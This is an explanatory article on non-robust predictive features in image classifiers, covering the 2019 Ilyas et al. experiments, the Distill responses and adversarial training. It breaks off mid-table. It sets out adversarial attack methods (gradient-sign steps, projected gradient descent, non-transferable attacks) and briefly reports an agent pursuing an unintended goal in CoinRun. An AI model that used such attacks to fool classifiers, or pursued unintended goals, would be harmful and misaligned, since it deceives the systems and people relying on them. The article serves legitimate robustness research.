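# Predictive but non-robust features in classifiers: wrong goal, faithful label prediction or different concepts?

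## What are non-robust predictive features, and what is in dispute about them?

In machine learning, a non-robust predictive feature is a pattern in the input that helps predict the correct label, but that a very small, deliberately chosen change can erase or turn into evidence for a wrong label. Researchers have studied such features mostly in image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows. People do not use these patterns to recognize pictures, and mostly cannot see them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that image classifiers' well-known vulnerability to such small changes comes largely from these features. Their experiments have held up, but researchers agree much less on whether the results show that the classifier has learned the wrong thing, exactly what it was trained to do, or the right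 thing in an unfamiliar way.

### Classifiers, training and the panda

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns one label from a fixed set. It computes the label using a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers collect images that people have already labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the formula's answers mostly match the labels.

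The match has an exact measure. A loss function $\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$ takes an image $x$, its correct label $y$ and the parameters $\theta$, and gives a number that is high when the classifier assigned the correct label a low probability. Standard training looks for parameters that make the expected loss small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution, the probability distribution that the labelled images come from. In practice, developers replace the expectation with an average over the training images. They then test the classifier on new images from the same distribution, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. The formula depends only on how the classifier's outputs compare with the labels, and includes no term for ears, fur or anything else a person would use to recognise an animal.

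Classifiers that do very well on new images can still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a classifier for the large photo collection ImageNet, had labelled correctly. They moved the input values up or down by .007 on the network's own scale, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture. An adversarial example is an input like this, with a small change chosen to make a classifier err while the right label for a person stays the same.

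The change looks like faint noise, but it is not random. Goodfellow and colleagues computed it as

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss. The method moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

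Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation for how steps this small can overturn a confident answer. It is easiest to follow for a classifier that adds up its inputs with weights $w$, so that adding $\delta$ to the image adds $w \cdot \delta$ to the score. If each step has the same sign as its weight, every contribution raises the score, and the total increase is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. Because $n is enormous$, the increase can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. The effect does not require a deep network. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% wrong after a change of this kind, although the change was larger and people could still read the digits.

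An attack needs a size limit, because otherwise the attacker could paste a gibbon over the panda and the new label would be correct. Researchers therefore fix a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes in advance. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the most common choice as every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. With $p = \infty$, the limit applies to each input value separately, whereas with $p = 2$ it applies to the combined size of the changes, so an attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. A usual limit for images is 4/255, which means that no colour value may move by more than four of the 255 steps on its scale. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit for medical scans.

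The limit is a rough stand-in for "a person would still give the same label". For example, a slight rotation changes many pixels in a photograph by a lot but doesn't change its content. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations and smooth deformations as alternatives, and add that the right choice of $\Delta$ depends on the domain. So "robust" always means robust against a stated set of changes that people chose.

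Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the limit. The gap between it and ordinary accuracy can be almost total. Mouton and colleagues attacked classifiers for five kinds of medical image and found that those from standard training kept a robust accuracy of at most 0.04%. Models from adversarial training kept between 57% and 74%. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the loss after the worst permitted change to it. With $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ as shorthand for the average over the training distribution, the quantity to be made small is now

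$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

### Useful, robust and non-robust

Most explanations before 2019 treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused either by the huge number of dimensions in an image or by chance fluctuations in the training data. Neither account easily explains transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, even one with a different design and different training images. We would have little reason to expect transfer if each example exploited an accident of one model. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the models share something because the data contain it, and they gave definitions to make this precise.

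Their definitions use two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It could measure how furry the image looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixels that no language has a word for. For convenience, they shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one.

A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the correct label on the training distribution:

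$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so its expectation measures how well the feature correlates with the label. If the expectation is negative, $-f$ is a useful feature instead.

A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

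$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The infimum stands inside the expectation. The attacker looks at each image and picks the change that does most damage to that one.

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but under attack its correlation with the label drops below zero, so on average it points to the wrong label. In Mouton and colleagues' version for more than two labels, a feature that belonged to one class correlates with another after the attack.

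Usefulness here is defined over the data distribution, so a useful feature also helps predict labels on images the classifier has never processed. A pattern that fits the training images by chance but fails on new ones does not qualify. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, stress this with the term "data features", as opposed to blind spots in one particular set of parameters. Human relevance is not part of the definition. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

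They picture a classifier as a weighted vote among features:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\right)$$

In a deep network, the features in this sum are the outputs of the last layer before the final decision, and training sets the weights $w_f$ and the constant $b$. Standard training lowers the loss by giving weight to any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not that feature is robust.

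The definitions are slightly broader than the idea behind them. A function that combines a robust, predictive signal with a fragile one that predicts nothing can count as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experiments to rule out such cases.

### A worked example

A small invented example, modelled on one that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, shows how the best available predictor can also be the easiest feature to flip. The labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common, and the classifier can use two features.

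Feature A is a single input that equals the label in 90% of cases and its opposite in the other 10%. It might record whether an animal's ears are pointed. Its correlation with the label is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

Feature B is the average of 100 pixels. Each pixel has a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. Any one pixel predicts the label poorly, since its sign matches the label only about 62% of the time. The average has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. B's sign is wrong only when B falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so it matches the label 99.9% of the time. To compare B with A, we put them on the same scale. Over both labels together, B has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.316$, so its normalised correlation with the label is $0.3/0.316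 \approx 0.95$.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every input value by up to 0.6. The worst shift lowers A's correlation with the label by 0.6, to 0.2. The sign of A never changes, because an input of $+1$ only drops to 0.4. For B, the attacker moves all 100 pixels by 0.6 away from the correct label. This changes each pixel's mean, and therefore B's mean, from 0.3 times the label to minus 0.3 times the label. Averaging removed the noise, but it doesn't remove the shift, because the shift is the same in every pixel.

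| | Correlation, unaltered | Correlation, worst shift | Sign correct, unaltered | Sign correct, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 90% | 90% |
| Feature B | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A is a robust feature and B is a useful non-robust one. Because 0.6 is well below a single pixel's ordinary variation, no pixel would look suspicious on its own.

Training for accuracy alone makes a classifier rely on B. The most accurate rule for these data, which can be derived exactly, is to take the sign of roughly 2.2 times A plus 60 times B. For a typical image, B contributes about 18 to this total and A contributes 2.2, so A decides the outcome only when B is very close to zero, which happens in fewer than one in 200 images. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on A instead, because any weight on B increases the loss after the worst-case shift.

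Combining the inputs more cleverly would not help. Tsipras and colleagues proved a bound for data of this form, and with the numbers used here, any classifier that is right on at least 99% of unaltered cases is right on at most 9% under attack. With more pixels, an even smaller shift is enough. With 10,000 pixels, a mean of 0.03 gives the same 99.9% accuracy, and a shift of 0.06 reverses it.

The example proves that such a conflict can exist, but not that it exists in photographs. No classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the example's data, whereas people seem to manage both on many real images. The problem can also arise when accuracy and robustness are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a fragile one.

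### What the disagreement is about

It is now fairly well established that classifiers use features like B. Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images in which only non-robust features correlated with the assigned labels, and they did well on ordinary photographs. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the researchers whom the online journal Distill invited to respond, both initially sceptical, independently rebuilt the experiment and got the same result. Mouton and colleagues have since applied the method to medical images. On tissue slides, a model with only non-robust features to learn from reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

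How much these features explain is less certain. Some adversarial examples appear to be adversarial bugs, which exploit a flaw in one trained model without changing any feature that predicts labels. Crawford and colleagues call the 2019 theory widely accepted but argue that it overlooks these bugs. The original team does not really disagree. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they never meant to make.

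The larger disagreement is about interpretation, and it uses a distinction from research on AI agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them toward a goal its designers did not intend. If the agent had got stuck or died on the way, that would have been capability misgeneralization, a failure of the skills themselves.

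Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that an unintended goal can arise even when the designers specified the right one. It is harder to tell which kind of failure has occurred in a classifier, because it only returns a label and takes no series of actions that could help show what goal it is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues concede that goals and capabilities are difficult to separate in such systems, and cite the 2019 dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features.

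There are three competing readings of what a classifier's reliance on non-robust features shows. The wrong-goal reading is that the classifier has learned an unintended target, as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. The faithful-prediction reading is that the classifier predicts labels just as it was trained to and is wrong only by a standard it was never given. This is close to the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". The concept-mismatch reading, which the blog essay *Reasons not to trust AI* puts in terms of "alien concepts", is that the classifier has the intended target but sorts the world by categories or cues unlike human ones.

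## How did the 2019 experiments show that classifiers use such features?

Ilyas and colleagues used trained classifiers to separate robust from non-robust features, because non-robust features cannot simply be deleted from a photograph. They built new training sets in which, as far as possible, only one kind of feature predicted the label. They then trained new classifiers on these sets with standard training and tested them on unaltered photographs. A new classifier can only do well on those photographs if the features it learned predict labels there too. The paper also analyzes a mathematical model with Gaussian data, but its evidence about real images comes from the experiments with these training sets.

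The experiments used two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of equal size, such as airplane, frog and truck. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, cat and insect. The main classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used network design with 50 layers.

### Taking the non-robust features out

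An adversarially trained model should use mostly robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took these features from the model's penultimate layer, just before the final decision. For an image $x$, this layer outputs a list of numbers $g(x)$.

To "robustify" a training image $x$, say a frog, they picked another training image at random, say a truck, and adjusted its pixels to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

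They changed the truck picture until it produced nearly the same activations in the adversarially trained model's penultimate layer as the frog picture did. This took 1,000 steps for each CIFAR-10 image and 2,000 for each Restricted ImageNet image. The picture could change by any amount as long as every pixel kept a valid brightness. They then added the finished picture $x_r$ to the new training set with the label "frog".

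The unrelated starting image is essential. Had they started from the frog itself, the two responses would have matched at once, and all the frog's non-robust features would still have been there. The truck picture has non-robust features of its own, but these predict nothing in the new set, because the choice of starting image ignored the label. Trucks served as raw material for frogs as often as for ships or dogs. Written with the correlation from the definition of a useful feature, the aim was a distribution $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R$ in which

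$$\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] & \text{if the robust model uses } f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line holds only approximately. Ilyas and colleagues had no access to features that the robust model does not use, so they had to assume that the pixel changes did not affect those features.

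As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a classifier trained in the standard way instead of the adversarially trained one. The pictures in this control set tend to look like their starting images, so a person might see, for example, a truck labeled "frog".

They then used standard training on both sets. For CIFAR-10, the table gives accuracy on the original test images, first unaltered and then under attacks in which the combined size of the change (the $p = 2$ limit) is at most 0.25 or 0.5.

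| Training method and data | Unaltered | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A classifier trained in the standard way normally fails almost completely under the weaker attack. One trained the same way on the robustified images still got about half the test images right under that attack. To check that the attack wasn't too weak, Ilyas and colleagues ran it for up to 2,500 steps and also tried a different kind of attack. Accuracy levelled off at about 48%. It was nearly the same when they made the robustified images starting from random noise instead of another photograph.

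Networks of other designs gave the same results when trained on the robustified pictures. This suggests that the pictures did not simply work as a code for the first model's parameters, with no role for features. If they had, a network of a different design should have gained little from them, since its parameters are arranged differently. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no standard ingredient, such as the ResNet design or the usual training algorithm, makes a classifier vulnerable on every dataset, because the robustified set is a counterexample.

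The new classifier is still much less robust than the adversarially trained model behind its data, partly because it doesn't generalise fully. Under the weaker attack, it classified 77% of its own training pictures correctly, but only 62% of new pictures made by the same procedure. Its accuracy fell further, to 48%, on ordinary photographs because they differ from the robustified pictures. Accuracy also depends heavily on the size of the attack. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a similar classifier kept 42.2% accuracy when each value could move by 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. Standard training on the filtered data therefore produced a more robust classifier, but a determined attacker could still defeat it.

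More surprisingly, the control classifier, which had trained on pictures with apparently wrong labels, reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. This suggests that a network can learn the classes from patterns people do not notice. But the procedure did not limit how much the pixels could change, so some visible trace of the frog might have remained in the truck picture. Ruling that out requires keeping the changes small.

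### Leaving only the non-robust features

For the random-label dataset, Ilyas and colleagues turned the usual attack into a way of making training data. They started with a standard classifier $C$ and went through the training images one by one. For each image $x$, they drew a target class $t$ at random from all the classes, and then looked for the nearby image that $C$ would most confidently assign to $t$:

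$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}_C(x', t)$$

They searched with projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Each step moves the image a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss for the target label. Whenever a step would take the image further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the method moves it back to that distance. After 100 steps, they added the altered image to the new training set with $t$ as its label.

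The limit on the change to each image was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them moves each by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps on the brightness scale. A person looking through the finished set would see ordinary photographs with labels that seemed random.

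The shifted-label dataset uses the same attack but chooses the target differently. Ilyas and colleagues numbered the classes and always chose the next one, $t = (y + 1) \bmod C$, where $C$ is the number of classes and the last class wraps round to the first. The visible content of the pictures therefore consistently predicts the new labels, but the same association gives the wrong labels for ordinary photographs.

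A diagram in the published version by Ilyas and colleagues shows this procedure applied to a photograph of a dog. At first, its robust and non-robust features both indicate "dog". The attack then pushes the picture toward "cat". The picture still looks like a dog, because such a small change cannot overturn robust features such as the shape of the muzzle. But the classifier $C$ now labels it "cat", so its non-robust features must have changed to indicate "cat". The picture then enters the new training set with the label "cat", along with every other dog in the collection.

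A fresh classifier that trains on this set can lower its loss in two ways. It can learn to label images with dog-like muzzles and ears as "cat", or it can learn to label images with the faint patterns typical of real cats as "cat". Both rules fit every dog picture in the set. The second rule is also correct for images outside the set, but that gives it no advantage during training.

Given an unaltered test photograph of a dog, a classifier that follows visible shapes predicts "cat", while one that follows the faint patterns predicts "dog", even though no dog picture in the training set had that label. If the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet are numbered in the order the paper lists them, the only training pictures labelled "dog" were photographs of insects, altered to carry a dog's non-robust features.

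Accuracy on the untouched test images was as follows.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a classifier that had fully learned the visible rule in the shifted-label set would get almost everything wrong. Crawford and colleagues later obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted labels, both well above chance.

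The Restricted ImageNet result is harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 result, because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, while dogs make up 118 of Restricted ImageNet's 203 original classes. If each of those 203 classes supplies equally many test images, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, not far below 64.4%. But training on the shifted labels would not favor always answering "dog", because the most common label in the training set would be "cat", and always answering "cat" would score about 2% on the test images.

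### Why noise could not produce these results

Engstrom and colleagues explain why the experiment would have failed if adversarial examples exploited only meaningless quirks of a trained network. Suppose the first classifier gives a large weight to a pattern that has nothing to do with cats or dogs in real photographs. An attacker can then make the classifier output "cat" by adding a little of the pattern to an image and "dog" by subtracting a little.

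The classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the attacked pictures did much better than guessing on unaltered photographs, so the attack had added something that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs. If it had added only an unrelated pattern to the pictures labelled "cat" and the opposite pattern to those labelled "dog", a new classifier could still have fit the training set perfectly. But it would have done no better than guessing on unaltered photographs, where the pattern carries no information.

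Researchers had used the CIFAR-10 test images for years, so there was a further risk that training settings had come to suit those particular images. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected to see whether CIFAR-10 results carry over. The random-label classifier scored 55% on it and the shifted-label classifier 44%. Classifiers generally do worse on CIFAR-10.1, but both of these did better than expected from their CIFAR-10 scores.

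### Why shifted labels make the stronger test

The random-label set gives higher accuracy but weaker evidence that classifiers use non-robust features. A small attack cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly, and when the labels are random, a classifier may be able to learn from that shift alone.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that equals $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by at most 0.1. Under random labels, half the pictures with the new label "cat" are cats, whose feature the attack has raised to 1.1, and half are dogs, whose feature it has raised to $-0.9$. The average is $+0.1$. For the label "dog", the average is $-0.1$. The feature is therefore slightly correlated with the assigned label, in the same direction as in real photographs. A classifier could use this correlation to score above chance without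 using any non-robust feature.

With only two classes, shifting the labels means swapping them. Every picture labelled "cat" now shows a dog, with a robust feature value of $-0.9$, and every picture labelled "dog" shows a cat, with a value of $+0.9$. A classifier that learns from this feature will mistake real cats for dogs and real dogs for cats, so any leftover influence of robust features lowers its test score. Non-robust features have the opposite effect. In the worked example with 100 pixels, the attack changed feature B's correlation with the original label from 0.95 to $-0.95$, which is a correlation of $+0.95$ with the swapped label.

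Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Robust features alone gave 23.5% accuracy in the random-label set but only 6.81%, which is below chance, in the shifted-label set. The classifier's 43.7% accuracy from shifted labels is lower than its accuracy from random labels but more informative, because it was reached despite a consistent, plainly visible signal in the training data that pointed to the wrong answers.

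### Which signal did the classifier prefer?

At 43.7% accuracy, the classifier got more than half of the test images wrong. It might have labelled most of those by their visible content, which would mean that it had learned both rules and used the visible one more often. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues compared the classifier's answers with both the true labels and the labels shifted forward by one class, in an appendix to their paper. Agreement with the true labels is a sign that the classifier used non-robust features, and agreement with the shifted labels is a sign that it used visible ones.

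They also built a second shifted-label set by attacking an adversarially trained model instead of a standard one. Small changes rarely alter such a model's answers, so these pictures should contain few non-robust features that predict the new label. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Model used to make the shifted-label set | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with moved labels |
|---|---|---|
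| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the data contained the standard model's attacks, the classifier followed the non-robust signal about 2.7 times as often as the visible one, and its answers fit neither rule on 40% of images. With the adversarially trained model's attacks, it mostly learned the visible rule instead. So these networks can learn from visible shapes even when the labels are systematically wrong, but they relied more on non-robust features when those helped predict the labels.

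The same comparison for random labels is consistent with the concern about leakage. When the attacks came from an adversarially trained model, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 25.2%, still well above chance. Attacks on such a model work mainly by slightly changing robust features, so these changes alone would be expected to produce a modest score.

The ratio of 2.7 applies only to this training set. Because the attack searched for the change that would make the first classifier most confident in the target label, it may have made the non-robust features stronger than they are in ordinary photographs, and so easier to learn. The comparison shows that a classifier can prefer non-robust features when visible ones are also available, but not how much a classifier trained on ordinary data relies on each.

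### Do shared features explain transfer?

Ilyas and colleagues explain the transfer of adversarial examples between separately trained networks by the non-robust features those networks share. They could test this explanation because networks of different designs may differ in which features they learn easily.

Ilyas et al. trained five designs (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50) on the shifted-label set they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. A high score on ordinary test images would mean that a design readily learns the features that the ResNet-50 had used. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained classifiers of the same five designs.

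The designs that learned more from the shifted-label set were also easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. In Ilyas and colleagues' chart, test accuracy after training on that set lies between 25% and 50%, and the success rate of transferred attacks lies between 60% and 100%.

That chart counts any wrong answer as a success, but a network may get an altered image wrong for reasons unrelated to the attacker's target. Preetum Nakkiran, one of the researchers who responded to the paper, suggested counting a transfer only when the second network gives the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. The pattern also held under this stricter test. The proposed explanation predicts this specific error, because if both networks use the same "cat" features, an attack that adds them should make both label the image "cat".

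However, the experiment compared only five designs and did not vary the features directly. Designs that resemble ResNet-50 might both learn better from its attacks and share its other weaknesses, including some unrelated to predictive features. Nakkiran (2019) provided better support by constructing adversarial examples that do not transfer between models. Classifiers trained on these examples failed to generalise to ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues added this result to their chart, where it falls on the same trend line.

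Ilyas and colleagues accept that the theory does not cover every adversarial example, because Nakkiran's examples are adversarial bugs. They also do not attribute adversarial examples to the data alone. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a dataset can contain useful non-robust features that only some network designs can learn, and the spread among the five designs is consistent with that.

The results also depend on how much the attack is allowed to change each image. Ilyas and colleagues' main results for the random-label and shifted-label sets use one limit for each collection of images, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked how sensitive the outcome was to that limit. With a very small limit, the attack might not change each image enough for a new classifier to learn from, while a large one could start to alter what people see.

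The practical conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues requires none of this, only that some useful non-robust features exist. Even a classifier with no accidental flaws would be vulnerable to attacks through those features, unless its training discouraged their use.

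## What did the published replies of 2019 dispute?

The researchers who replied to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 mostly accepted the experimental results. They disputed what the new classifiers had learned from the altered pictures and how many adversarial examples non-robust features can explain. Two also thought the definition of a non-robust feature was too loose.

Six comments appeared in the journal Distill on 6 August 2019, three months after the paper, each with an answer from the original team. The organisers, Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, invited some respondents because they were already working on the results and others for their expertise. In the introduction to the discussion, Engstrom and colleagues explain that replication matters so much in this field because researchers have to attack their own models, and even careful ones can use a weak attack by accident. No respondent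 reported a failed replication. Some changed their minds about non-robust features as they ran their experiments, sometimes back and forth.

Engstrom and colleagues, the same six people who wrote the original paper, organised their answers around two hypothetical worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples arise because the classifier is sensitive to patterns that have nothing to do with the classes, and an attacker exploits that sensitivity. In World 2, the classifier relies on patterns that help it label new images, and an attacker reverses them. In World 1, better models, such as ones that overfit less to accidents of their training images, might be robust without further effort. In World 2, a model could have no such faults and still be vulnerable. The team argues that World 1 alone cannot explain the experiments.

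### Did visible features leak into the data?

A known weakness of the random-label set is that an attack can nudge a robust feature toward the new label. Goh set out to measure how much accuracy this leakage could produce.

For this Goh needed features that were certain to be robust, and took them from a robust linear model for CIFAR-10. The model has ten features, one for each class, each a weighted sum of pixels. For a weighted sum, the worst change of a given size can be calculated exactly, so a feature cannot seem robust just because the attack used to test it was weak. Goh then trained a linear classifier that received only these ten numbers, first on the random-label set and then on the shifted-label set, and tested it on ordinary images.

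A model using ten simple robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on random labels. Goh compares this with 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The random-label classifier for CIFAR-10 scored 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so the ten features recover about a quarter of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and leakage matters more than Goh's comparison suggests. Goh also calls the result a weak lower bound, since more complex robust features might recover more.

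A classifier trained on the same ten features with shifted labels reached 6.81% accuracy, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues reported for this dataset.

Ten linear features cannot show that every robust feature would fail in the same way. The better reason to expect failure is that a model that learned from the visible content of the shifted-label set would give wrong answers. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed this set largely because of the concern about leakage, and their main argument relies on it. They still use the random-label set to support the weaker claims that ordinary attacks change real features of the data and that models can learn from pictures whose labels look wrong to people.

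### Is the definition too broad?

In a second comment, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what a non-robust feature might look like. Goh again used weighted sums of pixels, because their behaviour under attack has an exact formula. Let $a$ be the list of weights, and divide the sum by its standard deviation $\|a\|_\Sigma$ so that the feature $f$ has variance one. Then

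$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term on the right is the feature's ordinary correlation with the label, and the second is the damage an attacker can do. The quantity $\|a\|_*$ is the furthest that a change of size one can move the weighted sum. If the attacker may change each pixel separately by up to $\varepsilon$, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The damage is the same for every image, because a given change to the input shifts the weighted sum by the same amount whatever the image.

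Goh applied the formula to pictures of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. The candidate features were the main patterns of variation in the pictures, ranging from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. The fine patterns were less robust and less useful than the broad ones, and no single pattern was both clearly useful and fragile.

But Goh found two ways to make such a feature by combining patterns. One is to add up many fragile patterns that each predict almost nothing. Feature B in the earlier worked example, the average of 100 faintly informative pixels, is of this kind. Goh considers this kind closest to what the original team had in mind.

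The other way is contamination, in which a robust useful feature is mixed with a fragile useless one. Take feature A from the same example, the single input that matches the label in 90% of cases. Let N be the average of 100 other pixels that contain only noise unrelated to the label, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The mixture A + 2N has a correlation of 0.78 with the label, nearly as high as the 0.8 of A alone. If the attacker again shifts every input by 0.6, A moves by 0.6 and 2N by 1.2, and the mixture's score against the label falls from 0.78 to −0.98. A + 2N therefore meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature just as B does, even though its predictive power comes entirely from A, which is robust, and N only adds fragility.

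If classifiers used only mixtures like this, the shifted-label experiment would have failed. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and an attacker alters every cat picture until the first model classifies it as "dog". The attack reverses N, but A still indicates "cat". A new classifier trained on these pictures with the label "dog" can learn to follow N or to do the opposite of A. On ordinary photographs, N is noise, and doing the opposite of A gives the wrong answer nine times in ten, so the new classifier would do much worse than guessing. The real classifier scored 43.7% with ten classes, so at least some of the features that the attack reversed must have been predictive in their own right, though contaminated features may also exist.

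Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, rejected the definition as vacuous. For any robust feature, one can write down a second function that gives the same value on every image the training distribution can produce, and a different value on images very close to them. The second function is exactly as useful as the first, but a tiny change to the image can reverse it. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has them. Such a function would also fail the shifted-label test, because an attack can reverse it without adding anything that distinguishes real cats from real dogs.

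In the revised paper, Ilyas and colleagues conceded Goh's point and left a better definition to future work. The practical test of a non-robust feature in this dispute is therefore whether a new classifier can learn it from attacked images and then use it on ordinary ones.

### Attacks that carry no useful features

Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples that fail that test. An ordinary attack that makes a network label a dog as a plane probably makes the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, so blue is a real clue to the class. The attack changes the picture in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss for "plane", and that direction mixes real clues with quirks of the particular network.

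To separate the two, Nakkiran trained eleven ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random starting parameters. One of them, $f$, was the target. The other ten, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, served as a check on what other networks would make of the picture. For an image with true class $y$ and a target class $t$, Nakkiran searched within the size limit for an altered image $x'$ that makes this sum small:

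$$\mathcal{L}_f(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathcal{L}_{f_i}(x', y)$$

The first term rewards changes that make $f$ output $t$, and the second penalises changes that move the other ten networks away from the correct output. Any change that networks of this kind generally associate with class $t$ raises the second term, so the search favours changes that affect only $f$.

Nakkiran then tried the altered images on newly trained networks, counting an attack as successful only when the network predicted the attacker's chosen class. Nakkiran also repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of attack. The last two columns show how often the new classifier's predictions matched the true labels of ordinary test images, and how often they matched those labels shifted to the next class.

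| Attack and size limit | Fools target | Fools new network | Retrained: true labels | Retrained: moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
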